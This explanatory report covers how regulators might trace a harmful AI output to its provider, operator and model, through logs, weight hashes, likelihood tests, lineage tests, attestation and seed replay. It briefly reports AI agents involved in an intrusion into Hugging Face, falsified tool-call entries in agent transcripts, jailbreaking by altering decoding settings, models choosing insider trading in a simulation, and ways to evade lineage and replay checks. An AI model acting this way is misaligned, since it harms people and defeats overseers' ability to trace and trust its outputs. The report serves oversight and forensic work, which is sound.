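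OpenAI objected that the sample would expose the private conversations of people uninvolved in the lawsuit. It proposed to search the logs itself for conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang rejected that proposal (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI complied after removing or masking personal information, and it restricted the publishers' ability to copy the data.

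In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI misled them about what it could search (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say OpenAI already had searchable logs with identifying details removed, and that the court had to settle for the sample because of how OpenAI described those logs. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that the publishers rely partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony. These are one side's allegations, but they show how hard it is for an outsider to know what a provider's records contain.

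A random sample suits the copyright case because the publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, but it is a poor way to find the one conversation a regulator needs. If the full collection held 10 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would have a 1 in 500 chance of including it. The sample also leaves out the API customers whose apps an AI regulator might be investigating, and the anonymisation removes the details that would identify an account.

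OpenAI's rejected proposal for a targeted search may be better for attribution. A search for one passage on one day would reveal far fewer people's conversations than a sample of 20 million. The regulator would have to trust the provider's search, but could test it by having staff generate a few distinctive answers from ordinary accounts, then asking the provider to find those along with the disputed text. If the provider missed the test answers, its failure to find the disputed text would mean little. If it found them, that would show only that the search works on recent logs, which might be more complete than older ones.

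### METR's access to OpenAI's records

An outside investigator can also examine logs with the company's agreement. After the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe two main sources of data:

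- a copy of about 1.2 million entries from a shared software cache, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files from AI agents;
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, including the models' written reasoning.

The researchers could ask OpenAI for more data but had no direct access to its infrastructure. They also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

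With these records, the researchers could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, identify the models those agents ran on, and reconstruct the order of events. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the researchers estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

The researchers also tested whether the records were complete. They took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, however, so the researchers believed they had a little over 90% of the activity itself. A regulator could check a provider's log the same way, by taking answers from an operator's records and looking for each one in the log.

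The researchers' findings depended heavily on which transcripts OpenAI selected. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, which led them to revise their report significantly. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of redaction.

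Wijk and colleagues estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries for some tool calls, though all the cases they found were small and obvious. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the software recorded them. There was also so much data that the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free API credits and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

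The hardest part of linking an output to a customer did not arise in this investigation, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests and the company was the provider, the operator and the account holder. The investigation also depended on the cooperation of OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information from the published report.

### Resellers, shared keys and unseen users

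When an operator rents a model through a reseller, the provider may see only the reseller's account, or nothing. For Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, the prompts and answers covered by Anthropic's 30-day rule stay with Amazon, but for Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data itself. Google also offers one version of Claude that it manages and another that Anthropic manages. An investigator who knows only that the symptom checker "uses Claude through Amazon" doesn't yet know which company has the log.

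For each extra company in the supply chain, the investigator must also make another request for evidence before that company deletes its logs. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that the companies use shared identifiers to link each log entry to the corresponding entry in the next company's log. Without them, the investigator has to match entries by time and length. If a reseller handles 1,000 requests per second, knowing the time to within one second leaves about 1,000 possible matches. If the answers' lengths are spread evenly over 500 values, knowing the exact number of tokens reduces this to about two.

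An API key is a secret string of characters that a program sends with each request, and anyone who has it can use the account. The log shows which key was used, but not which person or program used it. If the pharmacy uses one key for its public app, its staff tools and an outside contractor, the provider may not be able to tell from the log which of them sent a request. If someone stole the key, their requests would also appear under the pharmacy's name.

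If the logged request lacks the pharmacy's usual system prompt, it probably didn't come through the normal app. Unfamiliar network addresses or a sudden rise in use at night would also suggest a stolen key. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes a separate log of administrative events, including changes to users and keys, which remains available under zero retention. This log could help show when someone created or removed a key, but it doesn't contain prompts or answers.

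Anthropic lets operators send it profiles of their end customers, which it keeps until the operators delete them. These profiles contain no prompts or answers. If the pharmacy doesn't use such a feature, only its own log can connect the request to a patient. If its app requires no login, that log may contain only a network address, which a household or office might share.

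## Testing candidate models with their weights

If no log entry survives, an overseer may still compare candidate models with the disputed text or with a model file an operator was running. With copies of the weights, the overseer can check whether two weight files are identical, calculate how probable the text is under each model, and test whether one model descends from another.

### Comparing hashes

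The quickest test is to compute a hash of the weights file on the operator's server and compare it with one the provider registered when it released the model. A match makes it practically certain that the files are identical. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that a hash, unlike a model name, always refers to the same file because it depends on the file's contents.

A hash mismatch is much less informative than a match, because changing one number among billions produces a completely different hash, as does saving the same model at lower precision or in another format. When the hashes differ, the overseer needs a comparison that tolerates small changes. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples numbers from the same positions in two weight files and computes the cosine similarity between the two samples, which is 1 for identical sets of numbers and close to 0 for unrelated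 ones. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The registered hash also has to predate the dispute. If the provider supplies the hash after a complaint, it shows only which file the provider chose to hand over. Even a hash registered at release doesn't show that the provider was serving that file on the day of the harm.

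### Calculating how probable the text is

To test the text itself, the overseer gives each candidate model the original prompt followed by the disputed answer, and records the probability of each token in the answer. Because the answer already exists, the software can score all its tokens in a single pass. The likelihood ratio between models A and B is then

LR = exp(n × (average log-probability under A − average log-probability under B))

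where n is the number of tokens. Suppose the dosage advice is 100 tokens long, with an average log-probability of −1.2 under model A and −1.5 under model B. The ratio is exp(100 × 0.3), or e^30, which is about 10 trillion. Even if the other evidence made B a million times more plausible than A, the odds would now favour A by about 10 million to 1.

This ratio compares only two models, and a third could fit the text far better than either. If the models split text into tokens differently, the overseer should compare total log-probabilities rather than per-token averages, because the averages cover different numbers of tokens. Decoding settings also matter, because a model couldn't have produced the text under settings where top-p would have removed one of the text's tokens.

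The calculation can't distinguish between two operators running the same weights with the same system prompt and settings. If the pharmacy and the symptom checker share all of these, the average is −1.2 for both, and the ratio is exp(100 × 0), or 1, and would still be 1 for a 10,000-token text. If their system prompts differ, the overseer can score the text once with each prompt, and the result may favour one of the apps. The overseer would need both system prompts as they were on the day the text was generated.

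Between different models, length helps a great deal. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) gives an approximate error rate for a simplified case in which tokens are independent:

error ≈ exp(−nD)

Suppose the overseer is testing whether model A or model B wrote a text, with a fixed rate of false alarms on B's texts. The error is the chance of missing a text that A wrote. It depends on D, the average log-likelihood ratio per token in favour of B on texts that B wrote. If D is 0.3, 100 tokens are plenty. If D is 0.01, as it might be for two releases of the same model, the error at 100 tokens is about 37%, and the overseer would need 3,000 tokens to do as well as in the first case.

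Each token in a language model's output depends on the tokens before it. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) prove that attribution error rates fall exponentially with text length despite this dependence. The proof covers choosing between two known sets of models, and between one known model and an unknown source that is distinguishable from it. The paper also shows that an investigator without exact probabilities can estimate them by sampling the model repeatedly. In most of the settings tested, 1,000 samples worked nearly as well as the exact values, so weights make this test easier but aren't always essential.

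### When the prompt is unknown

A screenshot may show the patient's question, but it won't show the system prompt or any documents the app retrieved. Without them, the overseer calculates the wrong probabilities. For example, "500 mg" is much more likely after a question about paracetamol than with no context.

Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, measured how access to the prompt affects tools that distinguish AI writing from human writing. They had Llama 2 summarise news articles, then scored its summaries and human-written texts by average log-probability. Their measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.998 with the prompt and 0.474 without. The first figure overstates the detector's accuracy because the researchers added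 prompts only to the AI texts, which made them easier to identify. Another limitation is that a different model, GPT-2 XL, did the scoring. Still, the second figure shows that log-probability can fail to distinguish AI text from human text when the prompt is missing.

A missing prompt should distort a comparison between two candidate models less, because both lack the same context and some of the error cancels. But the ratio can still shrink drastically. If the averages without the prompt were −2.40 and −2.45, 100 tokens would give a ratio of e^5, or about 148, instead of 10 trillion. The overseer can repeat the calculation with several plausible prompts. The finding is fairly safe if model A gives the text the higher probability under all of them, but if the result changes with the prompt, the overseer should report that instead of picking one.

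Another approach needs the provider's training records but no prompt. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the fact that models retain data from late in training better than earlier data. If a text reflects the random order in which one developer's model was trained on its examples, the text probably came from that model or one derived from it.

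The version of the test that takes less computation counts phrases that the text shares with each batch of training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. The other version repeats the last part of the training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model finds the text more probable than the retrained copies do. For a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the text had no connection to the model. In a quarter of trials it was 0.06 or higher, which is too high to be reliable evidence. In tests on very small models, the method stopped working after fine-tuning on 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

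### Testing whether one model descends from another

If an operator claims to have built its own model, or runs a file whose hash matches nothing on record, the overseer can test whether the model's weights come from a known model.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, a different team from the one behind the rank-based test, rely on a quirk of neural networks. A model's layers contain thousands of hidden units, small computing elements whose order is arbitrary. Two models trained separately have no reason to put similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned copy inherits its parent's order. The test has four steps:

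1. In each layer, pair the units of one model with the most similar units of the other.
2. Measure how closely the positions of the paired units agree.
3. Convert the agreement into a p-value, here the probability of agreement at least this strong if the models had started from separate random weights.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

In a trial on 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the descendants, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the original model. The p-values are exact under the test's assumptions, so the overseer can set the false-alarm rate in advance. The test also correctly classified two models as unrelated when they had been trained on the same data from different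 random starting points.

Shuffling a model's hidden units after fine-tuning can defeat this test without changing the model's answers. The researchers therefore designed a second test, which matches the hidden units of the two models in two different ways and checks whether the matches agree. Unlike the first test, it doesn't guarantee exact p-values, but it distinguished the related pairs of models from the unrelated ones, and it still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also show which layers of a large model a developer reused in a smaller one.

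A positive result means the two models share an origin. Either could be the parent, or both could descend from a third. A negative result doesn't rule out distillation, in which a developer copies a model by training a new one on its outputs, because the new model starts from its own random weights.

Other tests are much less reliable. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, counting any similarity score of at least 0.5 as a match:

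| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS (84 related and 588 unrelated pairs) | Weights directly | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal activity related to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between conflicting prompts | 100% | 71.4% |
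| TrFP | How activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

At that threshold, a match from REEF has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is worthless as evidence. One reason is that, with 200 inputs and 8,192 measurements for each, REEF's similarity formula gives two sets of unrelated random numbers a score of 0.976. Correcting the formula isn't enough, because models trained on similar data come to represent text in similar ways. A higher threshold would reduce the false matches, but even with the corrected formula, one Qwen model scored as more similar to an unrelated model than to its own fine-tuned version.

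Tang and colleagues developed TrFP themselves, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation. The 672 unrelated pairs also come from the same 56 models, so they are weaker evidence than 672 separate trials.

The tool by Bin Adil and Aamir is more practical for a regulator with many models to check. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a model instead of about 15 GB, and takes around two minutes on an ordinary computer. It identified the right parent for all 13 descendants in its benchmark and wrongly flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs. With so few unrelated pairs, the actual false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%, in which case a match would have a likelihood ratio of only about 35. The tool also classed one lightly fine-tuned model as just a compressed copy, a mistake that could hide a change made by the operator.

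Bin Adil and Aamir describe a positive result as "statistically consistent with derivation" and report typical scores for unrelated models alongside it. They had in mind a 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group found a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied copying. Outsiders could learn little from that figure until they knew that unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

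Searching a large collection can also produce many false matches. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, so testing them all with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 2,900 false matches. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists such false matches as a problem that still needs study. An overseer should therefore use other evidence to narrow the candidates before testing them.

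Lineage tests can also fail to show that two models have the same developer. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that earlier weight-based methods couldn't reliably distinguish pairs of different-sized models in the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, from pairs of unrelated models. The paper's method compares how the overall magnitude of the weights varies from layer to layer, and it separated the two groups better. The method could suggest which company built an unlabelled model even if the model's exact parent isn't available.

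An overseer who has a suspected parent model but can only query the operator's service can still run a weaker test. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that checks whether the service agrees with the suspected parent on the next token more often than with a set of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of true relationships, and 90–95% of its matches were correct. The largest of those models had 4 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

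### Looking for the cause inside a model

With the weights, an overseer can also investigate why a model gave a harmful answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating the results of the available tools as forensic indicators, not automatic proof of a cause, because on large models these results are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce.

Weight comparison subtracts the weights of a known good version of a model from those of the suspect one. In the healthcare app's copy, it could show which layers fine-tuning changed most. But any fine-tuning changes some weights, and the differences don't show which changes affected the dosage advice.

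Activation analysis records the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. An overseer might find a pattern that appears before dangerous advice but not before safe advice, though the pattern could accompany the dangerous advice without causing it. The overseer can better test for causation by suppressing the pattern and rerunning the prompt. If the advice becomes safe and unrelated answers stay the same, the evidence for a causal link is much stronger.

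Training-data attribution estimates which training examples most increased the likelihood of an answer. Retraining the model without those examples tests the estimate directly. This is feasible for a small fine-tuning dataset but rarely for a model's original training.

An overseer should also consider that there may have been no tampering. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list poisoned data, hidden backdoors and several other attacks as possible causes, but also include a model that worked as built and still produced a harmful answer. Someone who looks only for poisoned data will probably find a few suspicious examples in any large dataset.

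### Testing without taking a copy of the weights

Providers have good reasons not to hand over their weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a leak can't be undone. Tang and colleagues point out that someone who obtains weights without permission can fine-tune or compress the model to hide its origin. A thief could also run the model without the provider's filters or logs. Mistral's Miqu-70B leaked, for example, and Zhu and colleagues used their test to show that it was related to Meta's Llama 2.

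The simplest alternative is on-site inspection. The overseer brings the disputed text and the testing software to the provider's premises, runs the tests there and leaves with only the results. This allows nearly all the tests described above, but the overseer has to trust that the provider's computers run the software faithfully and that the files on them are the ones that served customers. Comparing the files with hashes registered earlier would help verify that they are the same files.

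Attestation from secure hardware can provide evidence created at the same time as the output. As the model loads, a protected part of the chip computes hashes of the weights and software, then signs them with a key that the machine's operator can't read. If the system also signs each answer, the overseer can link it to a particular model and configuration without seeing the weights. The overseer must trust the chip's manufacturer, the secrecy of the chip's keys and the software whose hash the chip signed. Attestation can't help with outputs produced before the provider installed the system.

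A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove, for example, that those weights give a particular text an average log-probability of −1.2. With a proof from each provider, the overseer could calculate the likelihood ratio without receiving either model.

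These proofs are slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 100 tokens of dosage advice would take about three days. Another system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to create the commitment for a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Multiplied by the number of tokens in a 2,000-token answer, those times come to about 23 days and more than 18 days.

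Karvonen and colleagues reasonably call such overhead impractical for a live service. An investigation into one text can tolerate more delay. It also needs only one pass through the model to score the whole text, whereas generating the text took one pass per token. The total computation is about the same, though, so the time saved depends on how proving time grows with the length of the text. These measurements, from 2024 and 2025, cover fairly small models, so a proof for a leading model could take much longer.

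A provider can use fewer resources by storing a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer, usually 5 to 20 bytes per token. Someone with the weights can later run the text through the model and compare the resulting activity with the record. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, their version of this method could detect a 4-bit copy of the model from two tokens. However, the record shows only that the text and the activity are consistent, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model and store a matching record.

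Zero-knowledge proofs of a text's probability have a similar limit, because a model can assign a probability to a text it never generated. Checking how the software chose each token, for example by replaying the request with a known seed, can help show whether the model generated the text.

| Arrangement | What the overseer must trust |
|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | The provider handed over the version that was in service |
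| On-site inspection | The same, and the provider's computers run the tests faithfully |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer, its keys and the attested software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system, and that the committed weights were in service |
| Stored record of internal activity | The provider recorded real answers, and whoever checks them has the right weights |

### Open-weight models

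When a developer has published a model's weights, the overseer can download them and run every test without anyone's permission, but anyone else can download them too. Suppose the dosage advice came from an anonymous account on a health forum, and the likelihood test strongly favours an open model such as Llama. Thousands of people may have the same weights, and the test can't distinguish between these users if they run the model in the same way. The developer has no log of their use, and any of them can leave out the watermark.

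The file's history may also be unclear. According to earlier research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite, more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no listed parent model, and nobody verifies the listings that exist. Lineage tests can fill some of these gaps, but they identify a model's ancestors, not the person running it.

A regulator is more likely to be able to trace a text to its operator if the operator changed the model. If a healthcare app fine-tuned an open model and kept the result private, no other operator has the same weights. A text that is much more probable under those weights than under the public version's suggests that the app produced it. This test works only if fine-tuning noticeably changed the probabilities of the words in the text.

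Otherwise, the overseer has to find the operator by other means, such as the forum's account records or the bills of the company that rented out the computers. The model's licence may also help. As Kuditipudi and colleagues note, Meta's terms require products that use Llama 3 to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", so a search for that notice could find apps to investigate. It would miss any operator that ignored the rule.

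## Replaying an output from its decoding settings

A model's weights give the probability of each possible next token, but the decoding settings and a random draw determine which one the user sees. An investigator with a record of the settings can replay a logged request to check whether the claimed model and settings produce the recorded answer. The record can also help show whether the settings contributed to the harm. For example, a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which could lead the model to state the wrong dose of a drug.

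### How the software picks a token

Most modern serving programs, including the open-source vLLM, pick tokens with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. Karvonen and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Keep only the k tokens with the highest logits, if the operator has set such a limit (top-k).
2. Remove any tokens that the top-p setting excludes.
3. Use the seed to generate a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail of high values.
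4. Multiply each random number by the temperature, add it to the token's logit, and pick the token with the highest total.

The chosen token is therefore the one with the largest value of

z_i + T × g_i

where z_i is the token's logit, T is the temperature and g_i is the random number, or noise. Over many draws, each token wins as often as its probability says it should.

Suppose the model is about to write a dose in milligrams and has three candidate tokens:

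| Token | Logit | Noise | Total at temperature 1 | Total at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10" | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | **1.75** |
| "20" | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| "100" | 0 | 1.8 | **1.8** | 0.9 |

At a temperature of 1 the software writes "100", and at 0.5 it writes "10". The logits and the noise are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the temperature alone. With this noise, the output switches at a temperature of about 0.87. A top-p of 0.9 would also have prevented the "100", because at a temperature of 1 the other two tokens already have 91% of the probability.

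An investigator also needs to know which sampling method the software used, because the same seed can give different tokens under different methods. Hugging Face's software, for example, draws a single random number and looks up where it falls in the list of cumulative probabilities.

### Why the same request can give different answers

At a temperature of 0, the noise has no effect and the software always picks the token with the highest logit. Repeating a request should then give the same answer, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave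 it as "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a program that computes (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gets 0, but if it computes 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) it gets 0.1. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions can depend on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The effect on the logits is usually tiny and matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

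Batch-invariant computation fixes the order of additions regardless of batch size. When the researchers used it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with the method in SGLang, another open-source serving program. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so an answer can be repeatable at temperatures above 0. A different chip or software version can still change the result, so a regulator would need to match the provider's chips and software or use the provider's own system.

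Without batch-invariant computation, a failed replay is weak evidence that a record is false. The most common of the 80 answers appeared in 78 of 1,000 runs, so two runs would match at most 7.8% of the time. A regulator who required an exact match would wrongly reject at least 92% of genuine records in that set-up. Shorter answers are easier to repeat, and in this experiment a 100-token answer would have matched every time.

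### Checking an answer token by token

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small rounding differences. The investigator needs the model's weights, the prompt, the decoding settings, the seed and the recorded answer. The software feeds the prompt and the whole answer through the model and recreates the sampling noise from the seed. At each position, it computes which token the model would have picked after the recorded text so far, so one early difference doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison.

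The score for each token is

score = (z_v + T × g_v) − (z_r + T × g_r)

where v is the token the investigator's software would have picked and r is the recorded one. If they are the same, the score is 0. Suppose the pharmacy's log gives a temperature of 0.5 for the request in the table above, but the recorded answer contains "100". The investigator's software would have picked "10", so the score is 1.75 − 0.9, or 0.85. Rounding usually produces much smaller gaps. The software caps very high scores, and gives the maximum to any token that top-k or top-p should have removed.

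The investigator then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues measured normal variation by running the correct configuration on two types of chip, with the model on one chip or split across four. An investigator could set the threshold so that only 1% of batches from such runs exceed it.

A regulator would have to decide which set-ups count as honest and defend that choice, because accepting a wider range makes small deviations harder to detect. For the largest model tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hugging Face's software gave scores about as high as those from a deliberately compressed set-up. The main comparison excludes these Hugging Face runs.

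Karvonen and colleagues also measured how often the recorded token was exactly the one their software would have picked. They did the checking on H200 chips:

| What produced the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct set-up, H200 chip | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Correct set-up, A100 chip | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
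| 4-bit copy of the model | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

At least three-quarters of tokens matched even with the wrong seed, because a model often gives one token nearly all the probability. A match rate as high as 80% is therefore still strong evidence that something in the record is wrong.

A small temperature change is hard to detect because a change of chip can affect the output more. In tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, answers from the correct set-up on an A100 matched the replay less often than answers produced at the wrong temperature on an H200. When both types of chip were allowed, Token-DiFR's average score was no better than chance at detecting a temperature change of 0.1 with a false-alarm rate of up to 1%, even with 10,000 tokens. When the chips and software were the same, a few thousand tokens were enough.

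Larger deviations are much easier to find. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy of the same model from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With false alarms limited to 1%, the figure was 0.977. At 100 tokens, about the length of the dosage advice, it was only 0.79 for a 4-bit copy but 0.998 for a wrong seed. The investigator could get more tokens by adding other answers from the pharmacy's log, but the result would apply to the answers as a group and might not hold for the disputed one.

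A good score shows that the log entry is consistent with the claimed configuration, but not that the user received that answer. A dishonest provider could generate a harmless answer with the same settings and log it instead, so the investigator should compare the logged text with the screenshot. If they match, the provider can't realistically have searched for a seed that produces those exact words. It could more easily have logged a false prompt telling the model to repeat the text, so the investigator should also check the prompt against the operator's own log.

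A seed can also help identify which deployment produced an output when the weights alone don't settle it. The pharmacy and the symptom checker may be equally likely to give the dosage advice, but if their logged requests used different seeds, only replaying the request that produced the advice should closely reproduce it.

### What different combinations of evidence can show

| What the investigator has | What it can show | What remains unknown |
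|---|---|---|
| Settings but no weights | What the operator asked for, and how today's service behaves with those settings | Whether the provider used the recorded model and settings |
| Weights, prompt and settings but no seed | Whether the text is about as predictable as it should be, and whether top-p or top-k should have excluded any token | Whether the software picked these tokens from the claimed model |
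| Weights, prompt, settings and seed | Whether nearly every token is the one the claimed configuration would have picked | Who wrote the prompt and who chose the settings |

Without the seed, the investigator can calculate the text's average surprisal, as when comparing candidate models. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method needed about five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect some problems, such as quantisation. But it detected the 0.1 temperature change that Token-DiFR's average missed on mixed hardware, so both are worth calculating.

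Surprisal is easier to manipulate, though. A 4-bit copy normally produces slightly more surprising text than the original. Lowering the copy's temperature to compensate made the surprisal test little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

At a temperature of 0 there is no random draw, so the investigator doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference, so a large difference doesn't necessarily mean a company is serving a worse model. A dishonest company could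 also pass the test by serving the right model only when a customer asks for a temperature of 0.

Activation-DiFR, which compares stored records of the model's internal activity, also needs no seed. Each record is a random projection, which reduces thousands of internal values to a few numbers. The method detects quantisation very well but is a poor test of the decoding settings. With 16 tokens and a 1% limit on false alarms, it was barely better than chance at detecting a wrong temperature or seed.

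### Which services still expose seeds and settings

Commercial services don't reliably give customers what they need to replay an output. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), which OpenAI has since archived, introduced a seed for two models and promised "(mostly) consistent" outputs. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support for settings now varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, and recommends a different interface, Responses, for new projects. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, one user said that the seed worked only through the older Chat Completions interface.

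Microsoft offers a seed setting for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud as a preview feature. Microsoft says it will make its best effort to return the same result when a request is repeated with the same seed, but doesn't guarantee this.

Some newer models don't let operators choose sampling settings. According to the gateway service OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for that model. An operator's log could therefore show a temperature of 1.5 that had no effect on the answer. The regulator would have to ask the provider which settings it used.

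A provider's software may still record a seed that its customers can't see, so a regulator has reason to ask for it. Replay is more practical when an operator runs an open model itself, because vLLM and SGLang both accept a seed for each request. If the healthcare app logs its seeds, an investigator who has the app's fine-tuned weights could use Token-DiFR without the original provider's help.

### Whether settings make harmful answers more likely

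In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported getting models to answer harmful requests just by changing the generation settings. Their method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for a well-known attack that adds strange text to the prompt. But for each request they generated 392 answers, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a classifier to pick the most harmful one. For the other attack, they generated one answer per request.

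Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, repeated the experiment with 49 answers at each setting. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with temperature. This is partly because high temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success, and small chances add up:

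chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p)^K

where p is the chance for each answer and K is the number of answers. If p is 1%, there is a 98% chance of at least one harmful answer in 392.

The chance that a single answer is harmful matters most for attribution when one patient asked once. If a regulator is judging an operator's decision to use a setting for thousands of patients, the chance of at least one harmful answer matters more, because even a slight increase in each patient's risk can make it almost certain that someone will get dangerous advice.

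Later studies found that the effect varies greatly between models. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested seven models on a simulated opportunity for insider trading, with 300 runs at each temperature:

| Model | Share of runs with insider trading |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, rising to 53.3% at 0.6, then falling |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at temperature 0, rising to about 30% at 0.7 and above |
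| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59–76% at all temperatures, falling slightly as temperature rose |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B | About 0% at all temperatures |

The scenario had already been published, so the models that always refused may have learned to recognise it. About nine in ten of DeepSeek's violations at temperature 0.6 would not have been expected at temperature 0. But at a fixed temperature, different versions of the scenario with the same choice and trade-offs changed DeepSeek's violation rate by as much as 70.7 percentage points. An investigator who looks only at the temperature could therefore miss a bigger effect from the operator's instructions.

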